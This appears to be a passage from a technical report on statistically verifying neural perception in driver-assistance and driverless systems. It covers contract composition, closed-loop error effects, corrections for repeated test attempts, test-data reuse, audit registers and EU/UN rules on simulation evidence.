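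The drone must stay more than 1 m from a wall and the floor, and move closer whenever it is far from either. It combines satellite positioning with a second estimate from a camera and motion sensors. The proof covers scenes with good satellite reception and limited wind, and the tool simulates the remaining scenes.

| After 8 hours of simulation | Braking | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scenes covered by proof | 35% | 53% |
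| Runs counted without weak merge | 3,594 | 1,752 |
| Runs counted with weak merge | 5,519 | 3,718 |
| Of these, simulated | 3,643 | 1,738 |
| Lower bound without weak merge | 91.55% | 99.61% |
| Lower bound with weak merge | 94.59% | 99.81% |
| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The composition rule explains the braking figure. The tool obtained a bound of 95.59% for perception, and 0.9559 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.9459.

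The drone's gain comes entirely from the larger count. Neither drone campaign had a violation, so counting about twice as many runs roughly halves the upper bound on the failure rate, from 0.39% to 0.19%.

The braking gain of three percentage points is harder to explain. Without weak merge, 220 of 3,594 runs (6.1%) violated the perception contract, compared with 197 of 5,519 (3.6%) with it. Both campaigns estimate the same probability, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. If the proved scenes contain no violations, the campaign without weak merge should have found only about 128 violations. Either the simulated sensors broke their assumed specifications in some of the proved scenes, or the two campaigns drew different mixes of scenes. With 128 violations, the campaign without weak merge would have supported about 95.4% for perception, and weak merge would have added only 0.2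 points.

The braking counts also leave out the runs that Scenic rejected, which were 559 of 4,153 in the campaign without weak merge. Counting them all as violations, the conservative choice, would lower the pass rate from 93.9% to 81.2%.

Vin and colleagues describe their baseline as testing the system as a whole, which is accurate for the drone but not for braking. The braking baseline tests only perception and then subtracts the same 1% for the brakes. A direct test would count the runs in which the car came within 5 m of the car in front. If none of the 3,594 runs did, the test would support a bound of 99.8%, far above either published figure. Splitting a system into contracts can therefore weaken the result considerably, because many component failures are harmless.

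Neither example contains a trained network. Each sensor reading is the simulator's true value plus a modelled error, which for the braking system's camera is a little random noise. The studies show that the tool can combine evidence, but not that the method gives useful bounds for real learned perception. The sensor specifications are also assumed to hold without exception. If the radar broke its specification in 1% of the scenes it covers, up to 0.35% of all runs could contain violations that the argument does not cover. Vin and colleagues state that their test-based bounds are sound only for the simulated system, so a carmaker would still have to account for differences between the simulator and the real world.

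Writing the proofs may be a smaller obstacle than it used to be. The researchers spent significant time writing the braking proofs by hand, while the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. The tool generates each theorem from the contracts and Lean checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI. But Lean can't detect a contract that leaves out something important.

### Multiplying confidences

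The braking argument multiplies the confidences of its two uncertain parts, 0.999 × 0.999, to get 99.8001%. This requires the two bounds to be independent, which Vin and colleagues state as an assumption. However, their tool can use each simulated run as evidence for every contract, and bounds computed from the same runs are generally dependent. The braking example avoids this conflict because it tests only one contract.

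The union bound adds up the chances of error, as in the Bonferroni correction, and doesn't require the errors to be independent. Two estimates with a 0.1% chance of error each therefore give a joint confidence of at least 99.8%. Multiplying the confidences, which assumes independence, gives only one part in a million more, so the assumption isn't worth making. For 100 contracts at 99.99% confidence each, multiplication gives 99.005% and the union bound gives 99%. The two differ substantially only when the total chance of error is already too high.

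Engineers who test several contracts on the same runs can do better than either rule by counting a run as a pass only if it satisfies all of them. If all 459 runs satisfy both the perception contract and the brake contract, the carmaker can claim with 99% confidence that at least 99% of runs satisfy both. Combining two separate bounds from the same runs would support only a claim about 98% of runs, with 98% confidence. The joint count also allows for any dependence between the violations.

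### The closed-loop problem

Braking changes the gap, which changes the next image, so the distribution of the network's inputs depends on the controller. A bound measured with one controller may therefore not hold with another, even if the network and the Scenic program stay the same.

Suppose that the network violates its contract in 3% of runs in which the gap falls below 20 m, and in 0.5% of all other runs. With a cautious controller, the gap falls below 20 m in 10% of runs, and

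p = 1 − (0.1 × 0.03 + 0.9 × 0.005) = 0.9925.

A controller that brakes later might let this happen in 30% of runs. Then p would be 0.9875, and the same network would no longer meet the requirement.

A fixed set of test images leaves out this feedback. If the images come from drives by careful humans, few show the view after a late reaction. When the network runs in the car, one overestimate can delay braking and lead to these unfamiliar situations, where further errors may be more likely. The accuracy on the image set then overstates how well the network performs in the car.

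*A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* proves that if one component satisfies its contract with probability β₁ and another with probability β₂, the pair satisfies both contracts with probability at least β₁ · β₂. The theorem requires that the two components have separate random inputs and that neither controls an input that the other's contract treats as random. The carmaker can't use the theorem because its perception contract treats the gap as random, while the braking system controls it.

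Under the theory, we can avoid this problem by not assigning probabilities to the shared input. The perception contract must then hold for every sequence of gaps that the controller might produce. Sampling can't establish this, because the contract has no single probability p of holding when the gaps have no specified distribution.

*ScenicProver* avoids the problem by requiring all bounds to refer to the same distribution over runs of the complete system. The tool can meet this condition for the contracts it tests because it simulates all the components together. The condition is harder to meet for a declared assumption. Vin and colleagues suggest that outside testing could supply the 99% figure for the brakes. A track test would give a figure for the speeds, temperatures and braking commands on the track, but the composition rule requires one for the mix of these conditions that occurs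 in the simulated runs.

The same condition limits the advantage of retesting only the components that changed. A proof that covers every run stays valid when another component changes, but a sampled bound for the network needs new runs if the controller changes.

### Perception models built from test images

A contract sorts runs into those where the network was accurate enough and those where it wasn't, and the proof has nothing to offer for the second group. An alternative is to model the network's errors and compute their consequences. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, did this for TaxiNet, a neural network from Boeing that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from camera images. The method has five steps:

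1. Divide the aircraft's sideways position into five bands and its heading into three, which gives 15 states.
2. Run the network on test images from each state and count how often it reports each of the 15 states. The resulting table is called a confusion matrix.
3. Divide each count by its row's total to get the probability of each estimate in each true state.
4. Work out the aircraft's next state for every estimate, using the controller and a simple model of the aircraft. This gives a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one.
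5. Compute the probability that the aircraft ends up more than 8 m from the centre line or more than 35° off course, using the model checker PRISM.

Păsăreanu and colleagues had built such a model for TaxiNet in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), from 11,108 test samples. Watson and colleagues split the images into bright and dark, because the network's estimate of the heading was correct for 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was centred and straight, the network gave the correct estimate for 499 dark images and one particular wrong heading for 621. For bright images, the counts were 964 and 44.

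They then calculated the risk over two periods of 20 time steps. Each figure is for the worst starting distribution in which the aircraft is centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%.

| Lighting in the two periods | Probability of leaving the safe range |
|---|---|
| bright, bright | 3.0% |
| bright, dark | 32.3% |
| dark, bright | 36.8% |
| dark, dark | 55.1% |
| all images pooled | 30.7% |

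The pooled model is ten times too pessimistic for a bright day and much too optimistic for the dark. It treats the light as changing at random at every step. The researchers warn that the absolute numbers come from a highly simplified model.

They also derived a bound on the error probability for longer journeys. If every period has an error probability of at most ε and leaves the aircraft in a state where the same limit applies to the next period, the bound after k periods is 1 − (1−ε)^k. With ε = 0.01 in bright light, the error probability after ten periods is at most 9.6%. If bright and dark periods can follow each other in any order, the smallest ε they report is 0.306, and the bound reaches 84% after five periods. Ordinary statistical model checking can't cover an arbitrary order, because it needs a probability for each possible order.

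This approach avoids part of the closed-loop problem. The confusion matrix gives error rates for each state, so a new controller changes how often the aircraft visits each state but not the error rates within it. Engineers can therefore recompute the result without taking new pictures. This requires the network's errors to depend only on the lighting and the current state, which Watson and colleagues explicitly assume.

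That assumption is doubtful when errors persist. Suppose the carmaker's network overestimates the distance in 10% of frames, and five such frames in a row delay braking too long. In a Markov chain that draws a new error for every frame, any particular five frames have a one in 100,000 chance of all being wrong. If the errors come from reflective cars and last for the whole run, the chance is one in ten.

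The probabilities in the matrix are also point estimates without confidence bounds. If 250 images of one state never produce a particular wrong estimate, the true rate of that error could still be as high as 1.8%, at 99% confidence, but the model assigns it probability zero. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) criticises an earlier confusion-matrix model for this, because a model that is too favourable can lead engineers to approve an unsafe system.

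Two other papers address parts of this weakness. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds its model from recorded runs of the complete closed loop and requires the model to cover the real system's behaviour at a stated confidence. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), the perception system uses conformal prediction to report a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. The model describes how likely each set is in each true state, and a safety filter uses the reported set to restrict the available actions.

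### Monitoring assumptions on the road

A bound of p ≥ 0.99 describes a population of runs, so a driver may still be in a run that fails. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that evidence from contracts is conditional, and propose run-time guards that detect when a condition fails and switch the system to a safe action. In later work on the taxiing aircraft, they monitor the network's outputs against the condition they computed for it, because proving that the network always meets this condition is infeasible.

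Some assumptions are easy to monitor, such as those about rain, which a car can measure. But the accuracy of the distance estimate depends on the true distance, which the car doesn't know, so a monitor can only estimate the probability that the guarantee holds.

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, describe this problem for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. Their safety proof assumes, among other things, that the obstacle detector misses no obstacle, reports none that doesn't exist, and measures distances accurately. Which assumptions matter depends on the situation. Once the vehicle has detected an obstacle, it no longer matters whether the detector tends to miss them. (The printed formula swaps the conditions for missed and false detections, but the text has them the right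 way round.)

Assumptions about the same component tend to fail together. Murky water can cause missed obstacles, false alarms and wrong distances at once, so Ruchkin and colleagues warn against simply multiplying the monitors' confidences. If the argument needs two assumptions to hold and they share a cause of failure, the product underestimates the chance that both hold, which is cautious. But if the argument needs only one of two redundant sensors to work, ignoring a shared cause overestimates the chance that at least one does. Two sensors that each fail 1% of the time would both fail once in 10,000 cases if they were independent, but once in 100 if every failure came from heavy rain that blinds both.

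*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) tested several ways to combine two monitors. It measured the average gap between the stated confidence and how often the system stayed safe or, for a simulated car that had to climb a hill, reached its goal.

| Confidence used | Average gap, hill-climbing car | Average gap, underwater vehicle |
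|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.111 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.239 |
| Product of both | 0.129 | 0.107 |
| Square of the product | 0.213 | 0.239 |

The product roughly halved the gap for the car but barely improved on the better single monitor for the underwater vehicle. In the worst confidence range, it also overstated safety by about 18 percentage points in both studies. Squaring the product removed this overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but made many values needlessly low. For the car, squaring hardly changed the overconfidence. These monitors can serve as warnings, but an 18-point error is far too large for a monitor's output to replace the carmaker's 99% bound.

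The carmaker can instead include the monitor in the system it tests. The new contract would require that the estimate stays within 10% or that the monitor raises an alarm early enough for a fallback, such as gentle braking based on radar alone. The carmaker has to prove that the fallback is safe, and can then test the new contract with the usual 459 runs. The monitor's accuracy doesn't need a separate bound, because each run shows whether the alarm came in time. Since a monitor that always raises an alarm would pass, the carmaker needs a second contract that limits false alarms.

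## Keeping a guarantee valid through retuning and retraining

A statistical bound applies to one fixed network, tested on runs that were not used to build it. In practice, engineers retrain and retest a network that fails its test campaign, and a network that passes gets an update a few weeks later. Each new set of weights is a new component with its own p, and each new test is another chance for a bad network to pass by luck.

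### Twenty attempts at one test

Suppose the carmaker trains 20 versions of its distance estimator, and each has a p of exactly 0.99, the borderline value. Every version takes the 459-run test on fresh runs and passes only if there is no violation. One version passes with probability 0.99^459, or 0.992%. The chance that at least one of the 20 passes is

1 − (1 − 0.00992)^20 = 18%.

The carmaker would release that version and report 99% confidence, although the whole process had an 18% chance of accepting a borderline network. After 70 versions, the chance is above one half. Networks just below the borderline have nearly the same chance of being accepted, but clearly worse ones have a much lower chance. With p = 0.98, for example, the chance that any of 20 versions passes is only 0.2%.

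The test has to protect the public even when retraining achieves nothing. It therefore has to allow for the attempts being repeated trials with the same chance of passing, even though the engineers may be right that they improve the network between tests.

### Dividing the error probability among attempts

Statisticians call the chance of at least one wrong acceptance the family-wise error rate. The Bonferroni correction, used earlier for separate cells, keeps this rate below δ by dividing δ among the attempts. If the carmaker allows 20 attempts, each gets an error probability of 0.01/20 = 0.0005, and the zero-failure rule then requires 757 runs instead of 459.

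This plan ends after the twentieth attempt. If the engineers don't know how many attempts they will need, they can give attempt number j an error probability of

δ / (j(j + 1)).

These shares never add up to more than δ. Since 1/(j(j+1)) equals 1/j − 1/(j+1), each subtracted term in the sum cancels the next added one, and the first j attempts together use δ·(1 − 1/(j+1)).

| Attempt | Runs with δ/20 for each | Runs with δ/(j(j+1)) |
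|---|---|---|
| 1 | 757 | 528 |
| 2 | 757 | 637 |
| 4 | 757 | 757 |
| 10 | 757 | 926 |
| 20 | 757 | 1,060 |
| 100 | not allowed | 1,376 |

The schedule needs fewer runs for the first three attempts and more from the fifth. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) proves the general result for any shares that add up to at most 1. Its example, a share of 6/(π²j²) for attempt j, would require 508 runs at the first attempt and 1,104 at the twentieth. The guarantee covers every accepted version at once, so the carmaker can keep testing after a success and choose among the versions that passed.

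Failed attempts need few runs, because the engineers can stop at the first violation. A network with p = 0.99 has its first violation after about 100 runs on average. Most of the extra computation is therefore spent testing the version that passes. At the twentieth attempt, that version needs 298 more runs under the equal split than in a single test, which takes about 22 hours on one machine at 4.5 minutes per run.

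Good networks also become less likely to pass. With p = 0.999, a version's chance of passing falls from 63% in the 459-run test to 47% with 757 runs and 35% with 1,060. With p = 0.995, its chance at the twentieth attempt under the schedule is 0.5%. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* warns that a zero-failure rule may never accept anything if even the best design sometimes fails. In its example, a design is allowed to fail in up to 10% of cases, and the best design fails in 7.4%. By the paper's formula, a million attempts with δ = 0.0001 have less than a 2% chance of accepting any design. The remedy is to permit more violations and require more runs at later attempts.

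### Recycling the budget after a success

Dividing δ equally among versions wastes some of it when most versions are good. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) study updates to medical software and pass an approved version's share of δ on to later versions. If the approval was correct, that version can't have been a wrong acceptance, so its share is unused. If the approval was wrong, the family-wise error has already occurred, and later tests can't make it occur again.

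If the carmaker splits the 1% error probability into 20 equal shares and the first version passes, it can test the second with an error probability of 0.001, which takes 688 runs instead of 757. The most aggressive plan assigns the whole 1% to the first version and passes it on after each approval. Each version then needs only 459 runs, but once one fails, no error probability is left for testing later versions.

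The carmaker also has to decide what the 1% covers. It could start a new budget after each release, so that each release has at most a 1% chance of being wrongly accepted. Over 50 releases, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance could then reach 39%. That may be acceptable if each release replaces the one before. Starting a new budget after a failed attempt is never acceptable, because it brings back the 18% chance of error.

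Engineers can also use e-values when choosing among several finished candidates. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (Hartog and Lei, 2026) shows how to combine e-values so that engineers can check all the candidates at any time. With 20 candidates and the simplest correction, the stake in each bet must reach 2,000 euros instead of 100. A bet on p = 0.999 reaches that after 840 runs without a violation, instead of 509. The list of candidates must be fixed in advance, so the method doesn't suit versions that engineers create in response to earlier results.

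### Testing every version on the same scenes

All these calculations assume fresh runs for each version, but many teams reuse a fixed set of test scenes or the same random seeds so that versions are easy to compare.

The danger is clearest when the engineers look at the failures. A network with p = 0.98 fails in about nine of 459 scenes. If the engineers add those nine scenes to the training data, the next version may memorize them and pass all 459 while p stays at 0.98.

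Scores alone can have the same effect. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which an analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. Because the labels were random, no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and combined the best 500 into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets, but its accuracy on new data was 50%.

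The more engineers learn from a reused set, the more it can mislead them. If they learn only whether each version passed, the number of possible histories is limited, and each history leads to one next version. Dwork and colleagues show that dividing δ by the number of possible versions restores the guarantee. With 20 verdicts, the engineers could end up testing any of 2^20 − 1 versions, about a million. The number of scenes needed grows only with the logarithm of that count, so 1,838 scenes are enough. If the engineers stop at the first success, every earlier verdict was a failure, so only 20 versions are possible and 757 scenes are enough.

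*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that uses this reasoning to test each new version of a model automatically. To measure accuracy to within 5 percentage points for 32 successive versions, with an error probability of 0.0001, the tool needs 6,279 labelled examples. To measure it to within 1 point, the tool needs 156,955, or about 63,000 if the developers never see the test results. After a test set has been used the planned number of times, the tool requests a new one and releases the old one to the developers.

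The limit on what engineers learn is easy to break by accident. If a test stops at its first violation, anyone who sees how long it took learns roughly which scene failed. There are then far more than a million possible histories.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Developers often need scores as well as verdicts. Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, an algorithm called Thresholdout, limits what those scores reveal. For each version, it does the following:

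1. Compute the version's average score on the training set and on the hidden test set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added, return the training score.
3. Otherwise, return the test score with noise added, and deduct one unit from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget is used up.

A developer whose versions don't overfit learns almost nothing about the test set and can keep querying it for a very long time. The theorem guarantees that, with a chosen probability, every answer given before the budget runs out is close to the true value. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy.

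However, the theorem requires about 138 million test scenes for 20 versions, 99% confidence and scores within 0.01 of the truth, even if the guarantee only has to hold until the first overfitted version. Dwork and colleagues say that the constants in the proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment used settings that the proof does not cover. A later bound in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) still allows an error at least ten times the threshold at 99% confidence.

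*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions, in which participants submit many models and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, it shows the previous best again. Participants therefore can't exploit small random fluctuations in the scores.

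The Ladder guarantees only that the published best score is close to the true best so far, not that every version gets an accurate score. Its worst-case error shrinks with the cube root of the number of test examples, compared with the square root for an ordinary estimate. For 20 versions and an error of 0.01, Blum and Hardt's formula requires about 34 million scenes. The formula allows for very long competitions, and counting the possible histories of only 20 versions brings the number below a million. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the required number also grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. The carmaker would face the same problem if several teams tested separately and then compared results.

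The carmaker hardly needs these methods for simulated runs. They help when examples are expensive to label, as in medicine, because the same labels can serve many versions. Feng and colleagues say that existing reuse methods need "immensely large datasets", and they design procedures for smaller medical datasets that also use the similarity between successive versions. A simulator provides the true distance without any labelling, and drawing a new scene takes seconds. Each version has to drive through every scene in its test, whether the scene is new or old, so testing 20 versions on 757 fresh scenes each takes no more simulations than testing them all on the same 757. Fresh scenes also let the engineers study every failure afterwards.

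Reuse makes more sense for real data, because the carmaker may have only a few thousand recorded drives with measured distances, and new ones take months to collect. It can replay the recordings through each version of the network, but this tests only its estimates, not how the car would have driven with them.

### Whether SMC-ES accounts for repeated checks

Because the *SMC-ES* method from July 2026 retrains a controller until a check finds no failure, it has the problem of repeated attempts. Curcio and colleagues train on the failed scenarios but draw fresh ones for the next check, so the training does not contaminate that check.

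The paper's correctness proof covers only one check. Every check uses an allowed failure rate of 1% and an error probability of 1%, with no correction for earlier checks. From the stated settings alone, 20 checks could have an 18% chance of accepting a borderline controller if the errors were independent, or 20% in the worst case. The loop also stops at the first success, which makes it more likely to return a controller that passed by chance.

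The checks in the experiments were stricter than their stated settings, since they required well over 1,000 clean scenarios, as noted earlier. If every successful check needs at least 1,000, the total chance of a wrong acceptance stays below 1% for up to 231 checks. The paper's results may therefore well have the stated confidence, but the proof doesn't establish this, and a user who replaced the check with the minimum of 459 runs would lose that confidence.

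The method takes its check from *Simulation-Based Design of Industry-Size Control Systems With Formal Quality Guarantees*, in which Esposito, Leva and colleagues (2025) used simulation to design a controller for a plant model with 1,276 equations. The correction for repeated checks was already known. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) presents algorithms that also alternate design and validation, and it bounds the total probability of returning a bad solution over all iterations. In *SMC-ES*, counting the checks and applying δ/(j(j+1)) at the jth check would add little to the computation, which took about 10,900 processor-hours for the largest task. A thousand clean scenarios already satisfy that schedule up to the 14th check.

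### Which changes void which estimates

Retraining is only one of the changes that can invalidate a bound, because p depends on the complete set-up.

| Change | Sampled bound on p | What the carmaker can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Network weights, including compression for a smaller chip | void | proofs about other components |
| Threshold inside the network's software, such as the confidence needed to report a car | void | recorded images, for debugging |
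| Tolerance in the contract | still valid for the old tolerance | recorded errors, if the plan included a bound on them |
| Braking controller | void, because braking changes the later images | accuracy figures for fixed images |
| Camera, lens or mounting position | void | tests that use no images |
| Simulator release | void for the new release | the old result, labelled with the old release |
| Scenario weights, such as the share of rain | void for the overall p | separate bounds for dry and rainy runs |

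A stricter tolerance of 8% needs a new campaign, unless the carmaker planned to bound the smallest score and that bound already supports 8%.

Separate bounds for each scenario can remain valid when the scenario weights change. Suppose the carmaker has 1,000 violation-free runs in dry weather and 1,000 in rain, and assigns half of δ to each group. It can then claim p ≥ 0.9947 for any share of rain. If the update also makes the rain heavier, the bound for rain is no longer valid.

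Some changes do not affect the guarantee, such as a simulator release that only fixes menus. The carmaker can show this by running the old seeds in both releases. If every recorded image and state is identical, both releases produce the same campaign. Small numerical differences are harder to dismiss because braking can amplify them.

A frozen network can also lose its guarantee when the input distribution changes, for example because new cars have unfamiliar shapes or traffic becomes denser. Renggli and colleagues describe monitoring for such drift as the reverse of their problem, since it tests one fixed model on a series of new test sets.

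### Carrying old evidence over a small change

Engineers who have adjusted only a few weights will want to avoid a full campaign. One idea is to compare both versions on paired seeds, so that they start from the same scenes and face the same random events. Let c be the probability that the old version passes a scene and the new one fails it. Then

p of the new version ≥ p of the old version − c.

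To support p ≥ 0.99, the carmaker could show that the old version's p is at least 0.995 and that c is at most 0.005, each at 99.5% confidence. Each claim takes 1,058 clean runs. The new version must drive through all 1,058 scenes for this comparison, while a direct test needs only 459. Paired seeds help find the scenes that an update has made worse, but they don't reduce the number of runs needed for the guarantee.

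Old runs save computation only if the carmaker doesn't have to simulate the new version in full. Suppose it has stored the images from each run, and the simulator gives identical results for identical seeds and commands. The carmaker can then feed the stored images to the new network and calculate the braking command for each frame. As long as the commands match the recorded ones, the car would have moved the same way and the camera would have recorded the same images. If they match to the end, the stored run gives the new version's exact verdict. If they first differ at six seconds, the carmaker has to simulate the run from that point on.

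This replay makes no assumption about the size of the change. Because it reuses scenes, however, the stored runs must not have been used to train the new version, and the engineers must know nothing about the results except that the old version passed. The carmaker also has to plan for the reuse. If it reserves half of δ for each version, the original campaign needs 528 scenes instead of 459. The savings may be small, because retraining usually changes every estimate slightly, and a controller that adjusts the brakes continuously will respond to each change.

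A bound on the difference between the old and new outputs would avoid the need for simulation. If the old version stayed within 8% in at least 99% of runs, and the new estimate never differed from the old one by more than 2% of the true distance, the new version would stay within 10% in those runs, given the same images. This requires two strong assumptions. The first is that the 2% limit holds for every image that can occur, which nobody can yet prove for a large camera network. The second is that the new estimates leave the drive unchanged. A proved limit could therefore work for a component that only records distances, but the carmaker's estimator controls the brakes, and braking slightly later leads to images that the old campaign never included.

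Renggli and colleagues' tool can limit the share of predictions that change between versions, and measuring that share requires no labels. With their example limit of 10%, accuracy can fall by at most 10 percentage points. That might be tolerable for a product recommender, but it is ten times the failure rate that the carmaker's contract permits.

### A record that an auditor can check

A campaign with 706 clean runs looks the same whether it was the third attempt or the thirtieth. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, argue that a statistical guarantee holds only if the monitoring, selection and analysis match the design that the method assumes. The carmaker therefore needs a record of the whole process, which it can keep as follows:

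1. **Freeze the set-up.** The engineers register the test plan described earlier, apart from the number of runs and the random seeds, which steps 2 and 3 supply.
2. **Assign the attempt.** The register gives the test the next attempt number, its share of δ, the number of runs and the number of violations allowed.
3. **Draw the seed afterwards.** Someone outside the development team supplies a random seed only once the first two entries are complete. All scenes follow from this seed.
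4. **Log every run.** The log includes crashes, rejected scenes and the verdict of each run, in the order in which the runs started.
5. **Close the attempt.** The register records the result even if the engineers abandon the test halfway. An abandoned attempt counts as a failure and its share of δ is spent.
6. **Release the scenes.** The engineers may now study the failures and train on them, and the register marks the seed as used.

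With the schedule δ/(j(j+1)), an invented register could look like this:

| Attempt | Share of δ | Runs required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50% | 528 | violation at run 83, rejected |
| 2 | 0.17% | 637 | violation at run 412, rejected |
| 3 | 0.08% | 706 | no violation, accepted |

The three shares add up to 0.75%, so the process stayed within its limit of 1%.

The outside seed prevents hidden attempts. Without step 3, a team could try 20 seeds and register only the one that passed. The engineers can still run as many private tests as they like, and should, because testing helps them submit better networks. Those tests don't count towards the limit, since no private result can serve as the official one.

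An auditor can check the checksums, add up the shares of δ and regenerate the scenes from the seed. Repeating a random sample of runs will uncover widespread errors. If 5% of the logged verdicts were wrong, repeating 59 runs would reveal at least one error with 95% probability. But a single concealed violation is enough to change the third verdict, and a sample would probably miss it. Repeating all 706 runs takes about 53 hours on one machine, which is reasonable for checking the campaign that the release depends on.

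## What regulators accept as simulation evidence

Even if an auditor confirms that the carmaker followed its test plan, an approval authority must still decide whether simulated runs are evidence about a real vehicle. Regulators of road vehicles, aircraft and medical devices all give simulation some role. In the rules and guidance described here, they ask manufacturers to justify their simulators and acceptance criteria, but they do not set a required probability together with a confidence level, as the carmaker's contract does.

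### Rules for driverless vehicles in late 2026

The most detailed rules on simulation are for driverless vehicles, but the carmaker's emergency braking supports a human driver. A separate United Nations regulation covers systems that assist a driver who remains responsible, and it has its own annex on simulation. For comparison, suppose the carmaker also puts its distance estimator and braking system into a driverless shuttle on a fixed route.

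In the European Union, the shuttle's driving system needs approval under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers driverless vehicles in a predefined area or on a predefined route, as well as automated valet parking. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended it in March 2026, adding requirements that let manufacturers sell valet parking systems in unlimited numbers, but left the simulation rules unchanged. For other uses, a small-series scheme still limits each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year.

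The UN vehicle forum, WP.29, voted for two further texts on 24 June 2026. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) calls one of them Global Technical Regulation No. 26. It doesn't bind anyone directly. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, each participating country is expected to start a process for bringing all or part of such a regulation into national law, and must explain in writing if it can't.

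The other text, UN Regulation 185, provides for participating countries to recognise one another's approvals. It is still a draft in early December, although news reports in June described the new rules as adopted. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries of the regulation on 30 July, and it becomes law six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of them object. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gives January 2027 as the starting date.

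### The EU's credibility assessment

The EU regulation allows simulation as evidence, particularly for scenarios that are difficult to test on a track or a road. But simulation can't replace the physical tests the regulation lists. For the shuttle, these include following a vehicle that brakes to a stop at 6 m/s² or more. This test is run on straight and curved roads, with a car, a motorcycle and a bicycle as the vehicle in front.

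Before a simulated result counts, the manufacturer has to show that the simulator is credible for that use. The main technical steps are:

1. Describe the whole set of simulation tools, including their assumptions, known limits and purpose in the safety argument.
2. Check the code for errors and estimate the numerical errors, such as those from rounding and from dividing time into steps.
3. Vary the inputs and parameters to find out which ones affect the results most.
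4. Compare simulated results with real measurements, for example of detection rates, time to collision or the moment when braking starts.
5. Estimate the uncertainty in the input data, the parameters and the structure of the models, and calculate how it affects the results.

If the resulting uncertainty is large, the manufacturer has to add a safety margin. The approach described earlier fits this step well, because the carmaker measures how far real errors exceed simulated ones and tightens the simulated tolerance accordingly. The regulation also requires the manufacturer to be able to repeat any random simulation exactly, which the carmaker can do with its recorded seeds.

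The manufacturer validates the simulator and writes up the evidence in a "simulation handbook". The approval authority assesses this document and may carry out its own physical tests, but it may not substitute its own judgement of the simulation team's expertise for the manufacturer's. The manufacturer also chooses how closely simulated and real results must agree, and has to justify the choice.

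One manufacturer could therefore accept a simulator whose detection rate is within 1 percentage point of the real one, while another accepts 5 points, and both could comply if they gave good reasons. A simulator that is 5 points too optimistic would make the carmaker's 99% meaningless, so an authority reading the handbook should compare the chosen tolerance with the failure rate that the simulation is supposed to support.

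### The number in a footnote

The EU regulation defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria for the vehicle overall and for each safety-relevant scenario. A footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an overall criterion, but allows other metrics and methods if the manufacturer can show that they rule out unreasonable risk.

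The footnote gives no confidence level, which makes a large difference. A fleet that drives for a million hours without a fatality has an observed rate of zero, which is below the suggested limit of 10⁻⁷. But at 99% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 4.6 × 10⁻⁶, 46 times the limit.

For individual scenarios, the regulation mostly sets physical conditions instead of probabilities. The driverless vehicle must avoid hitting a vehicle in front that brakes as hard as it can, provided nobody has cut in between them. When another vehicle cuts in while travelling 60 km/h slower, the driverless vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision at the cut-in is above 1.64 seconds. This figure applies to vehicles whose passengers are seated and belted. A contract that permits one violation in a hundred runs can't demonstrate compliance with such a rule. The carmaker has to show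 that the rest of the braking system prevents a collision when the estimate is wrong.

If the shuttle passes ten independent track tests, the carmaker can claim only that the shuttle would pass at least 63% of such tests, at 99% confidence. The track tests are more useful for checking whether the simulator's predictions match reality.

### What the UN texts ask for

The UN's approach grew out of its New Assessment/Test Method, which combines several kinds of evidence because no single kind is sufficient. In 2022, the forum discussed guidelines for validation and a second version of the method's master document, according to the session record in *Working draft Guidelines and Recommendations concerning Safety Requirements for Automated Driving Systems* (2022) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. These documents were not legally binding. In July 2024, a proposal listed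 by GlobalAutoRegs (2024) turned the guidelines on virtual testing into draft legal provisions.

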